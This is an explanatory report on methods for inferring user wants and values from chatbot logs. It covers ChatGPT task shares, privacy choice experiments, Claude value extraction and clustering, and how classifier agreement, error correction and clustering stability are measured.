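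Someone who pays $20 a month of her own money for a subscription presumably expects it to be worth at least $20 a month more to her than the free version. We can't infer that people who don't pay place little value on the assistant. They may find the free version good enough or be unable to afford the paid one. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate, based on choice experiments, that in 2024 generative AI gave Americans at least $97 billion in benefits beyond what they paid for it.

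### What people use ChatGPT for

The largest body of behavioural evidence concerns the tasks people use ChatGPT for. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The sample covered free and paid consumer plans but excluded business accounts, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training.

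Software first removed personal information from the messages. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then sorted each message into one of 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. Its input also included up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" means little by itself. The topics depend on fine distinctions. For example, asking for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times counts as seeking information, while asking for a personal training plan counts as practical guidance.

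Another classifier sorted messages by intent, labeling 49% as asking for information or advice, 40% as doing a task and 11% as expressing something. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe users' true intentions. According to Thoughtful Technologist, human readers' agreement on topics had a kappa of 0.46.

OpenAI now regularly publishes a successor, Signals, which uses the same classifier instructions. The October 2026 release covers a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the release's files. The table compares those figures with the original study's.

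| Share of messages | Original study, July 2024 | Original study, a year later | Signals, July 2024 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work, any topic | 47% (June) | 27% (June) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

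In the original study, the share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. In the new data, that share is about a fifth, roughly level with writing, and Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that the increase is smaller than the earlier figures showed.

The two series agree on the main trends, but their levels differ enough that comparing the latest figure from each can mislead. Work accounts for 27% of messages in one and 32% in Signals. Signals also starts higher, so some or all of the apparent recovery may come from differences between the datasets. OpenAI also adds a little random noise to the Signals figures to protect privacy. In a guide to the first release, it told researchers to treat the labels as "inferred behavioral categories, not self-reported attributes".

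### Why a task share is not a ranking of wants

Between June 2024 and June 2025, work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of all ChatGPT messages, but their number rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. Their share fell because other messages grew even faster, not because people lost interest in using ChatGPT for work.

How often people use AI for a task also doesn't show how important the task is to them. Someone may send forty messages to polish a cover letter and one to ask whether a doctor should look at a lump. A count of messages gives the cover letter forty times as much weight.

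Technical help probably fell in large part because users had other tools. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to alternatives, including coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that leaving out Codex and business accounts probably understates technical use. The omission is large, since Codex produced 64% of business customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output in June 2026, measured in tokens, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. People also choose different assistants for different jobs, so ChatGPT's task shares partly reflect which tasks they take elsewhere. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users but the main coding tool for 33% of those who used AI to code.

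Usage also depends on what a model can do. Requests for images and other media jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image-generation abilities, and stayed well above their earlier level. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports another increase, to 7.8% of messages, after a new image model came out in April 2026. Many people had probably wanted images before but had no good reason to ask a chatbot for them.

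Zou also asked people why they declined to use AI for particular tasks. The main reason was cost for information, coding and work, worry about data for personal advice, and distrust for companionship. Chatterji and colleagues find that only 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection, but this may partly be because some people who would like to discuss such things don't trust a chatbot with them. Message shares would rank what users want only if price, trust, habit, alternatives and the model's abilities affected every task equally, and they clearly don't.

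### Choice experiments

Researchers can control some of these influences by designing the options. In Zou's choice experiment, each participant made six choices, each time picking one of two imaginary AI plans or neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether people reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because price and features varied independently, Zou could estimate the effect of each separately, which is rarely possible with real subscriptions.

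Her *conditional logit* model gives each plan a score:

V = β(review) × Review + β(training) × Training + β(ads) × Ads + β(price) × Price

Review, Training and Ads are 1 if the plan has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and Price is in dollars. The chance that someone chooses plan 1 is e^V1 / (e^V1 + e^V2), which is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form. Here a plan's score comes from its features and price, whereas an arena estimates one score for each model.

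Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gives its value in dollars. Zou reports the dollar values but not the coefficients, so suppose that human review has a coefficient of −0.448 and each dollar has one of −0.04. A $20 plan with human review then scores −0.448 + (20 × −0.04) = −1.248. A $31.20 plan without it scores the same, since 31.20 × −0.04 = −1.248. People should choose the two equally often, so avoiding human review is worth 0.448 / 0.04 = $11.20 a month.

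Zou found that participants valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and keeping conversations out of training at $2.97. They valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks they considered not sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, as one would expect if they were reading the scenarios carefully.

However, nobody had to pay, and people tend to be freer with imaginary money. If they gave too little weight to price, the price coefficient would be too small and every dollar value too high. Comparisons between features are safer because the price coefficient cancels out. Even if both dollar values were double what people would pay, human review would still matter nearly four times as much as training. Zou likewise describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices.

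She also excluded choices in which people took neither plan, so the values describe trade-offs among people willing to take one. If those who care most about privacy often refused both, the experiment may have understated how much users as a whole care about it.

Outside the experiment, only 18% of participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection, although more than 80% said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations. Their concern may still have been sincere, since about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, whereas the experiment told them. In Zou's data, knowing the policy predicted protective steps, such as deleting chat history, better than concern did. However, people who already want to protect themselves may be more likely to look up the policy. Zou suggests checking the valuations against what users do when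 a company launches a real privacy feature or changes its prices.

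## How are value categories extracted from chatbot conversations?

Usage records show what people ask a chatbot to do, but rarely why they want it done a particular way, so researchers have begun to search conversations for signs of users' values. Huang and colleagues published a detailed method for this in April 2025. They mainly wanted to study the values in Claude's answers, and they recorded users' values under a much stricter rule than Claude's, which makes their results about users easy to misread.

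### From 700,000 conversations to a list of labels

Huang and colleagues began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from Claude's Free and Pro users between February 18 and 25, 2025. Many of these didn't call for value judgements, so a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first rated how subjective each one was on a four-level scale. "Is this HTML markup valid?" is level 1 because it has one right answer, "Debug this function" is level 2, designing a workout routine for someone's goals is level 3, and "Should I change careers?" is level 4. The researchers kept only levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample.

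This filter makes sense for studying Claude's values, since Claude has little chance to express any while checking HTML. It is riskier for studying users' values. A programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug and adds that she can't stand clever code has expressed a value, but her conversation might well be rated level 2 and excluded.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read each remaining conversation and wrote two or three sentences of reasoning about the values in it. It labeled each value in one to four words, without a preset list, or answered "none". Across the sample, it produced 3,307 different labels for Claude's values and 2,483 for users' values.

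Huang and colleagues built a hierarchy from the 3,307 labels. At each level, they used embeddings and k-means to group similar labels into neighbourhoods. A language model proposed broader categories for each neighbourhood, taking into account labels just outside it. The model then removed duplicate proposals, assigned every label to the best-fitting category, and renamed each category based on the labels assigned to it. Finally, the researchers read every category and rewrote names that were unclear, wordy or inaccurate.

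They had decided in advance on four levels, counting the labels themselves, with five categories at the top. A formula shrinks each level by the same factor:

factor = (5 / 3,307)^(1/3) ≈ 0.115

This would give about 380 categories at the first level above the labels and 44 at the next. The finished hierarchy had 266 and 26, presumably because the model removed duplicates. The researchers chose to have five top categories, whose content came from the conversations. These are practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge), social, protective and personal values.

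The hierarchy also covers only Claude's values. Huang and colleagues describe clustering tasks in the same way, but they describe no clustering of users' values, which they report as individual labels. Practical values make up 31.4% of all the values the model found in Claude's answers, but they give no equivalent figure for users.

### One rule for Claude, another for its users

Huang and colleagues told the labelling model to infer Claude's values from behaviour, such as which of the user's aims Claude supported, what considerations it added and how it redirected a request. To respect users' privacy, they told the model to record only the values that users stated explicitly. In their example, a user choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion says she wants everyone to come and the event to strengthen family bonds. The model should record "family bonds" but not "economic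 inclusivity", even though she alluded to the different costs. It also had to ignore plain requests for help, and any values in text that the user had pasted in for editing but hadn't written.

Under these rules, the model identified at least one value for Claude in 98.6% of conversations but none for the user in 54.9%, because those users hadn't stated a value in a form that counted.

One of the study's checks shows how much the rule matters. Huang and colleagues also had the model look for values that Claude had explicitly stated. Helpfulness fell from 23.4% of conversations to 2.5%, and professionalism from 22.9% to 0.9%. The most common value was thoroughness, at 4.0%, close to the 3.8% for authenticity, the most common user value. The comparison isn't exact, because Huang and colleagues also told the model to ignore Claude's routine politeness and professionalism. Still, the rule may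 account for much of the contrast they describe between Claude's highly concentrated values and users' more diverse ones.

The stricter rule also moved helpfulness from first to fifth place among Claude's values and professionalism out of the top ten. If the model had inferred users' values as freely as it inferred Claude's, the ranking of users' values might have changed just as much.

It can be hard to tell whether a user has stated a value or only implied it. The user who wanted shorter titles for artificial cakes complained that the existing ones were too long and hard to read. "Clarity" and "conciseness" follow almost directly from that complaint, but "efficiency" is more of an interpretation. In another of the study's prompts, the model had to identify how Claude responded to values that the user "expresses or strongly implies", and it could answer that there were none. With this looser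 wording, the model found user values in 64.3% of the conversations, compared with 45.1% under the explicit-only rule.

### Why the list of user values is not a ranking

These were the ten most common user values:

| User value | Share of subjective conversations |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% |
| Efficiency | 2.6% |
| Clarity | 2.2% |
| Professionalism | 1.5% |
| Directness | 1.5% |
| Thoroughness | 1.5% |
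| Clear communication | 1.4% |
| Accuracy | 1.4% |
| Simplicity | 1.3% |
| Precision | 1.0% |

Only about 8% of the conversations where the model found a user value had the label "authenticity". The list of values is decent evidence of what people say explicitly, so it could help a team decide how Claude should write. But it doesn't reliably show what people care about most, because they seldom mention what they take for granted. Someone asking about a medicine surely wants an accurate answer, but she is more likely to say so if the last answer was wrong.

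Nobody had asked these users what they valued. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also told their model not to infer values, but it was reading people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. People writing such a description have an occasion to mention honesty, even if they leave it out, whereas people asking for a packing list do not.

A label's meaning can also depend on the task. "Authenticity" appeared most often when people were creating marketing content, fiction and material to advance their careers. In a cover letter, it may mean being true to oneself, or only not sounding like a machine.

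The mix of tasks affects the percentages too. Huang and colleagues measured how much each value's frequency varied across tasks by dividing its standard deviation by its average. They count authenticity among the most consistent user values, but its standard deviation was still 2.28 times its average. If many more people had been applying for jobs that week, authenticity would probably have had a higher share, even if nobody's values had changed.

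Finally, near-synonyms split the count. If we merged "clarity" with "clear communication", their combined share would be between 2.2% (if the second label appeared only alongside the first) and 3.6% (if they never appeared together). Adding "simplicity" could raise it to 4.9%, ahead of authenticity. But authenticity may also have synonyms further down the list, so we can't tell which would come first if we merged all the synonyms.

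### Linking values to tasks

To find out which values go with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared how often each pair occurred with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. Suppose that a sample of 10,000 conversations gave these invented results:

| | Authenticity | No authenticity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Other tasks | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
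| Total | 380 | 9,620 | 10,000 |

Cover letters make up a tenth of the conversations, so if they had no connection with authenticity, we would expect them to have a tenth of the 380 labels, or 38. They have 80. The *adjusted residual* measures whether this gap is larger than chance would produce:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − row share) × (1 − column share))

O is the observed count and E is the expected count. The row share is the proportion of all conversations about cover letters (0.1), and the column share is the proportion with the authenticity label (0.038). So r = (80 − 38) / √(38 × 0.9 × 0.962) = 42 / 5.74 ≈ 7.3. The observed count is 7.3 standard deviations above the count expected by chance.

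Statisticians often treat a residual beyond 1.96 as significant, but with thousands of values, many would pass that threshold by chance. Huang and colleagues therefore required 4.33 when they tested all 3,307 of Claude's values against a task. "Historical accuracy" had a residual of 24.55 for analysing controversial historical events, and "creative collaboration" had a residual of 20.73 for writing science fiction. The researchers conclude that the first association is stronger and say residuals allow such comparisons even when some values are more common than others.

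That goes too far, because residuals also depend on the number of conversations. Suppose only 38 of the invented conversations had the authenticity label, and eight of those were about cover letters. The label would still be 2.1 times as common there as expected, but the residual would be only 2.3, well below the threshold. Residuals are good for deciding whether a link is likely to be real, but a rare value can be strongly linked to a task and still have a low residual.

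### How Anthropic Insights generalises the procedure

Huang and colleagues ran their analysis on Anthropic Insights, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced as Clio. It can look for other things besides values. A researcher writes a question, known as a *facet*, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The question might be what task the user is working on, or whether the assistant pushes back. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice and numerical facets. Ordinary software can compute some facets, such as the number of messages, without Claude.

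For open-ended facets, the tool embeds the answers and groups them with k-means. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and summary for it. The tool then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. In one example from Tamkin and colleagues, a user asked for a caption for a video about small-business marketing. The tool put the conversation in a cluster about social media captions, which was part of a broader cluster about social media content, itself part of one about digital marketing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

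The facet determines which conversations are grouped together. A request for a cover letter and one for a perfume advertisement would probably be far apart in a map of tasks, but could be close in a map of values if both users asked for something authentic. Tamkin and colleagues also found that conversations form a continuum more than a set of separate groups, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary.

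Facets also need an option for "nothing to report". Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a facet that records every user's attitude to running. If the facet has no such option, Claude might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. The "none" option in Huang and colleagues' prompts reduces this risk.

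To protect privacy, the tool instructs Claude to leave private information out of its answers and cluster descriptions. A model then removes any clusters that still contain private information. The tool also drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, so one very active user can't form a cluster alone. Anthropic merges some small clusters with others instead, which can combine unrelated activities. Huang and colleagues similarly removed any label that came from only one or a few conversations. These steps tend to remove unusual wants or merge them with more common ones, even if they matter a great deal to the people who have them.

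Readers can sometimes work out a suppressed number. If a cluster has 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the remaining conversation must have high frustration. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy breach unless it helps reveal something about an identifiable person or a small group.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, write their own facets, each for about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group asked what kinds of work people bring to Claude and found that more than half of conversations involved handing over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Since nobody could read the Claude conversations to check the answers, the groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. But people in WildChat use AI more casually,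 and Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with Claude's users.

### Starting from a fixed scheme

Researchers can also choose the categories first, then look for them in the text. They often take value categories from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. *Whose Values?* (2025) recounts that Schwartz derived ten values from the questionnaire answers of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The ten include security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, and a later version of the theory has 19. The theory arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite ones tend to conflict.

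In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) applied the 19 values to debates on Reddit. A language model marked each value in every comment as strongly endorsed, weakly endorsed, opposed or not expressed. They treat "not expressed" as missing evidence, not as a sign that the writer doesn't care about the value. In Huang and colleagues' data, by contrast, a user who rejects tradition and one who never mentions it both lack the label "tradition", although the first might get a different label, such as "rule-breaking".

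In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used models to rate ten Schwartz values in people's chats with friends, relatives and colleagues. In a pilot without a "no data" option, the models gave low scores to values that hadn't come up. The main study, with 18 participants and 79 chat logs, found that people express different values in different relationships. A classifier using only the values could match a conversation to the right relationship with twice the odds of guessing. Chatbot logs may therefore show only the values people express to an assistant.

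Using Schwartz's values lets researchers compare chatbot users with people who have filled in questionnaires or argued on Reddit. But the theory covers life in general, while most of the common user values in Claude's logs are qualities of good writing. It is hard to say, for example, which basic value a request for a clearer product title expresses. Huang and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch with Claude's own values. Each of Schwartz's values had an equivalent among Claude's, but few of the established frameworks they examined had a place for values such as "logical coherence".

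Schwartz's values are also supposed to guide a person across many situations, so a single conversation is weak evidence of them. *AI and My Values* (2026) instead had participants talk to a chatbot over several weeks before an AI described their values. The participants then judged the description in two-hour interviews. This makes the person the unit of analysis, but the study examined how participants perceived the description and did not try to establish its accuracy.

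Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, avoid inferring values altogether. They analysed 1,193 conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT, another public collection, asking what the user wanted the AI to do. They arrived at 57 types of request, which they grouped into 14 strategies and six broad modes:

- seeking information
- processing information
- getting guidance on procedures
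- creating content
- socialising
- managing the conversation itself

Shelby and colleagues classify users' observable actions because people can have very different motives for the same one. In their scheme, a request for a cover letter is content creation, while a complaint that the draft sounds robotic is feedback, which belongs to managing the conversation. The complaint counts as feedback whether the user values authenticity or is afraid that a recruiter will notice the AI. This makes the scheme easier to defend than a list of values, but it doesn't show why users want what they ask for.

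They also call taxonomies that language models derive from logs "brittle", because each describes one dataset and researchers need a new one for the next. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) shows the advantage of fixed categories. It applied one task scheme, with the same model and instructions, to three public collections. Requests for advice appeared in about 29% of conversations in both WildChat and LMSYS, but in 57% in ShareGPT. If each collection had its own categories, it would be hard to know whether such a gap reflected different users or different categories. However, a fixed scheme won't reveal kinds of requests that its designers didn't think to include.

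Researchers can combine the two approaches by exploring first and fixing the categories afterwards. Shelby and colleagues developed their scheme by reading conversations. Anthropic now recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended clusters for understanding what each category contains.

Anthropic followed this order in July 2026 in *Claude’s values across models and languages*. Researchers merged Huang and colleagues' 3,307 labels by hand into 339 values, and Claude marked each one as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations. They identified users' values the same way, but only to make sure that those values didn't explain differences between Claude models or languages. Because the sample drew equally on 20 languages and three models, a count of its user values would give speakers of the less common languages far more weight than they have among Claude's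 users.

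## How reliable are the categories?

According to Huang and colleagues, users expressed authenticity in 3.8% of subjective conversations with Claude. That figure could mislead in three ways, each of which needs its own check. Claude could have labelled many of the conversations wrongly. A second run on the same conversations could give a very different result. Even if the labels are correct and repeatable, readers could misunderstand what they mean.

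### Comparing labels with human readings

Huang and colleagues had six reviewers check the models' work on conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The 98.8% accuracy given in the paper's introduction is for values extracted from Claude's answers. For users' values, accuracy was 93.8%, or 75 conversations out of 80. The paper also reports 94% accuracy for the filter that removed objective conversations, counting only exactly correct scores on the four-level scale. The filter only needed to put conversations on the right side of the cut-off, which it did 97.8% of the time.

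The test of the values was fairly lenient. Reviewers judged whether Claude's list covered the values they would have come up with, and it is easier to accept a plausible list than to write the same one independently. Huang and colleagues also didn't test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. Finally, conversations that people submit as feedback may not be typical.

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on an AI platform, used a stricter test. Two research assistants sorted 1,600 sessions by the user's intent without seeing the model's labels, then settled their disagreements, sometimes with a third reviewer. The model matched their final labels in 83.9% of sessions. Because the model and the people had to reach the same answer separately, this result doesn't mean the model did worse than Claude. Most of the mismatches involved opening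 messages that were short, were ambiguous or had several purposes.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) also compares Claude's labels with independent human ones. Three people labelled 100 conversations, and Claude agreed with them 84.3% of the time on the type of emotional conversation, such as counselling, coaching or companionship. Agreement was 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user and 93.9% on whether the user mainly wanted content written.

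Anthropic revised its category definitions in pilot studies until agreement passed 80%. For example, it merged psychotherapy with counselling because the two overlapped heavily. This was sensible, but some of the agreement may come from dropping distinctions that were hard to draw.

### Why raw agreement flatters

Suppose that 3% of conversations contain a request for frank criticism. A classifier finds 85% of these (its *sensitivity*) and correctly leaves the label off 98% of the others (its *specificity*). In 10,000 conversations, we would get:

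| | Label applied | Label not applied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asked for frank criticism | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| User did not | 194 | 9,506 | 9,700 |
| Total | 449 | 9,551 | 10,000 |

The classifier classifies 9,761 conversations correctly, or 97.6%, but a program that never applied the label would get 97% right. When a category is rare, most of the agreement comes from conversations that clearly don't belong in it.

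*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this by subtracting the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, a perfect human reader would apply the label to 3% of conversations, and the classifier applies it to 4.49%. If both applied it at random at these rates, they would both apply it to 0.13% of conversations (0.03 × 0.0449) and both leave it off 92.64% (0.97 × 0.9551), so they would agree on about 92.8% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.976 − 0.928) / (1 − 0.928), or about 0.67, which means the classifier is useful but less reliable than the 97.6% agreement suggests.

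In real conversation logs, the mix of labels can have a large effect on measured agreement. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a model judged whether users had completed their tasks. It agreed with one human annotator on 52% of a sample (κ = 0.29) and with another on 39% (κ = 0.12). The sample overrepresented the less common labels, and adjusting for how often each label occurred in the full data raised the estimated agreement to 72% and 81%, respectively. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 62% of the sample (κ = 0.25), which suggests that the logs often don't show whether a task was completed.

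*LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who ask chatbots subjective personal questions, shows that measured agreement depends on the mix of prompts. Agreement between a model and one expert was 75% in a balanced sample, but would have been 89% in the natural mix. None of the study's categories applied to 64.4% of prompts.

A classifier with a good overall score can also be unreliable for one category. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) sorted conversations into asking, doing and expressing. The classifier handled the first two well. It found 78% of the conversations that human readers labelled as expressing, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled as expressing were correct. At those rates, it would report about 2.2 times (0.78 / 0.35) as many expressive conversations as there were. The paper therefore treats its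 figure for this category as a noisy upper bound.

### Correcting a share for classifier errors

In the invented example, the classifier would estimate that 4.5% of users' conversations contain a request for frank criticism, when the true share is 3%. It misses 15% of the 300 conversations that contain a request, or 45, and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,700 that don't, or 194. The false positives outnumber the misses because so few conversations contain a request. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation, where false positives cause most of the error for rare categories.

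Small labeling errors matter for Huang and colleagues' list of user values, because even the most common value, "authenticity", was found in only 3.8% of conversations. If Claude wrongly added that label to 1% of the conversations where it didn't belong, those errors would make up about a quarter of the 3.8%. The check of 80 conversations can't rule this out, since we would expect only about three of them to have the label.

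If researchers know a classifier's error rates, they can correct its results. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the way the errors produce the observed share:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

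In this example, that gives (0.0449 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0249 / 0.83 = 0.03, which matches the true 3%.

Such corrections can more than halve an estimate. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of UK police incident logs. Human reviewers rejected or downgraded many of these cases, and a simulation based on their decisions reduced the estimate to 5.0%.

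But the correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. In our example, a specificity of 0.97 would give a corrected share of 1.8%, and 0.99 would give 4.2%. To estimate a specificity of about 0.98 to within one percentage point, people would have to check around 750 conversations that don't belong in the category. Huang and colleagues' reviewers and Anthropic's three raters checked between 80 and 100 conversations per test, which is enough to detect a poor classifier but not to correct a share of 3%.

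The formula can also give a negative corrected share when the observed share is lower than the classifier's false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

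The correction also assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate in the test sample as in the full data. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* warns that a convenient test sample can give the wrong rates if the harder cases are unevenly spread. Anthropic took its test conversations from users who chose to share them, for example by submitting feedback or reporting bugs. If those conversations are easier or harder to label than ordinary ones, the correction will be wrong even with a large test sample.

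### Would a second run give the same groups?

In its August 2026 guidance on interpreting clusters from Anthropic Insights, Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusterings. Claude may describe similar conversations in different words, which can split one topic across several clusters. It may also put several small topics in the same cluster. Anthropic says that differences in cluster size can therefore reflect randomness in the model's output rather than real differences in how common a topic is.

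The tool also puts each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If someone asks for help with a CV and then for advice on staying calm in interviews, the tool will count only one of those requests.

Researchers can use the *adjusted Rand index* to measure how similar two clusterings are. Suppose the first run puts conversations A, B and C in one cluster and D, E and F in another. The second run moves C in with D, E and F. Of the 15 possible pairs of conversations, four are together in both runs and six are apart in both, so the runs agree on ten pairs. The plain Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67.

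As with labels, some of this agreement is due to chance. Random groupings with the same cluster sizes would agree on 7.6 pairs on average. The adjusted index corrects for this as kappa does, giving (10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6), or 0.32. A score of 1 means the clusterings are identical, and 0 means they are no more similar than expected by chance. The adjustment matters even more with hundreds of clusters, because both runs then put almost every pair in different clusters.

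*AgentGrad* (2026) had a language model group the same notes on improving an AI system five times. The adjusted Rand index between runs was 0.52 for one set of notes and 0.41 for another, so the model found some recurring structure but drew many of the boundaries differently. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports a Rand index of about 88% for a model that grouped mathematical proofs by approach. That index is not corrected for chance agreement, so the higher figure doesn't show that proofs are easier to group. The paper also notes that a method that put everything in one group would be perfectly consistent.

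Evidence from customer feedback is closer to the study of what users want. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly asked models the same questions about the same records, such as the top five reasons customers gave feedback. They measured how much the list of themes changed between runs:

churn = 1 − 2 × matching themes / (themes in run 1 + themes in run 2)

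If two runs each list five themes and only one matches, the churn is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, churn averaged 0.765, so on average most of the top themes in one run were missing from the next.

Part of this instability comes from how Bagal and colleagues compared themes. They counted two themes as the same if the embeddings of their names were similar enough. When they loosened or tightened this rule for another model, Claude Fable 5, churn on 1,000 records ranged from 0.44 to 0.81. A theme that drops from fifth place to sixth also disappears from a top-five list, even if its record count has hardly changed. But even 0.44 would be a problem for a company that chose its priorities from a single run.

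Churn fell to 0.104 when Claude Opus 4.8 used a fixed set of themes and previously stored labels for each record. Any theme that appeared in two runs had the same count in both, because the system looked up the stored labels instead of labelling the records again. The identical counts are therefore weak evidence that the labelling is reliable. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the set of themes could bring the instability back.

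A fixed starting list can also make categories look more stable than the data alone would. In *From Images to Tasks*, Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) had a model build a list of categories six times for Microsoft Copilot conversations in which users had uploaded images. Two researchers merged equivalent names by hand. Ye and colleagues conclude that the lists converged on the same ten categories, but the model had started each time with six categories from an earlier benchmark, and all six remained in every list. Of the four categories it added, only image editing appeared every time, and document processing appeared in only two lists.

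Finer categories tend to be harder to apply consistently. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) tested model-generated hierarchies for software engineering and found that annotators agreed less at deeper levels. The same may be true of Anthropic's hierarchies. If so, a broad group such as "digital marketing" is more reliable than a narrow one within it.

Even a highly repeatable result can be wrong. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), 11 language models sorted students' questions to a chatbot. On the questions that human experts also labelled, the models agreed with one another somewhat more (kappa 0.53) than the experts did (0.47). But the models' agreed labels differed from the experts', so adding more models to the vote would not necessarily have brought the result closer to a human interpretation. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested an older topic-finding method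 on artificial data with known topics. Repeated runs generally resembled each other more than they resembled the true topics.

### What a label means

A label may also reflect the researcher's question more than the conversation. If a facet has no "nothing to report" option, Claude has to guess, and Anthropic considers this especially serious when the facet is about what went wrong. Claude will then report a problem, however minor, even in an ordinary conversation, and the clusters will exaggerate how often things go wrong.

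Cluster names can exaggerate too. Anthropic instructs Claude to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to assess a conversation. This helps Anthropic find misuse but produces alarming labels. Legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats may become "overconfidence". Anthropic also gives the example of ordinary agreement with a user becoming "uncritical sycophancy". A researcher who took that label literally might conclude that users want flattery, even though they had only asked questions whose correct answer was yes.

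Anthropic's published accuracy figures don't show whether such labels are right. When Anthropic first tested the tool, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster. But that test covered only the topics of conversations, and Anthropic warns against citing it for clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. A model can recognise that a conversation is about divorce and still misjudge how the user feels about it.

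In its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic tested a classifier for emotional tone. When it sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral, the classifier matched 67.6% of the existing labels, compared with 73.4% for the best system at the time. Anthropic found that most mismatches on its tests came from different definitions, because its classifier considers only how people express themselves, not the subject. It is instructed to rate "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive. That label is correct under the definition, but a reader who took it to mean the user was doing well could be badly wrong.

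In 2026, Anthropic supported outside research that included an Oxford group's study of how people feel while using Claude. Anthropic removed one of the study's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading cluster descriptions.

Anthropic's teams revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this with Claude data because each new set of results would have needed a privacy review. They had practised on WildChat, but Anthropic (2026) found that some questions that worked on WildChat's more casual and creative conversations gave misleading results on Claude's. As a hypothetical example, a question about what the user enjoys might work for people writing stories but lead Claude to report that someone fixing a spreadsheet enjoys spreadsheets. Without access to the conversations, the groups had little chance of catching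 such errors themselves.

### Asking people about their inferred values

*AI and My Values* tested what value labels mean by showing each label to the person it described. The 20 participants, mostly students and young professionals, also completed a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. An AI then read weeks of their chats with a chatbot and answered the same questionnaire on their behalf.

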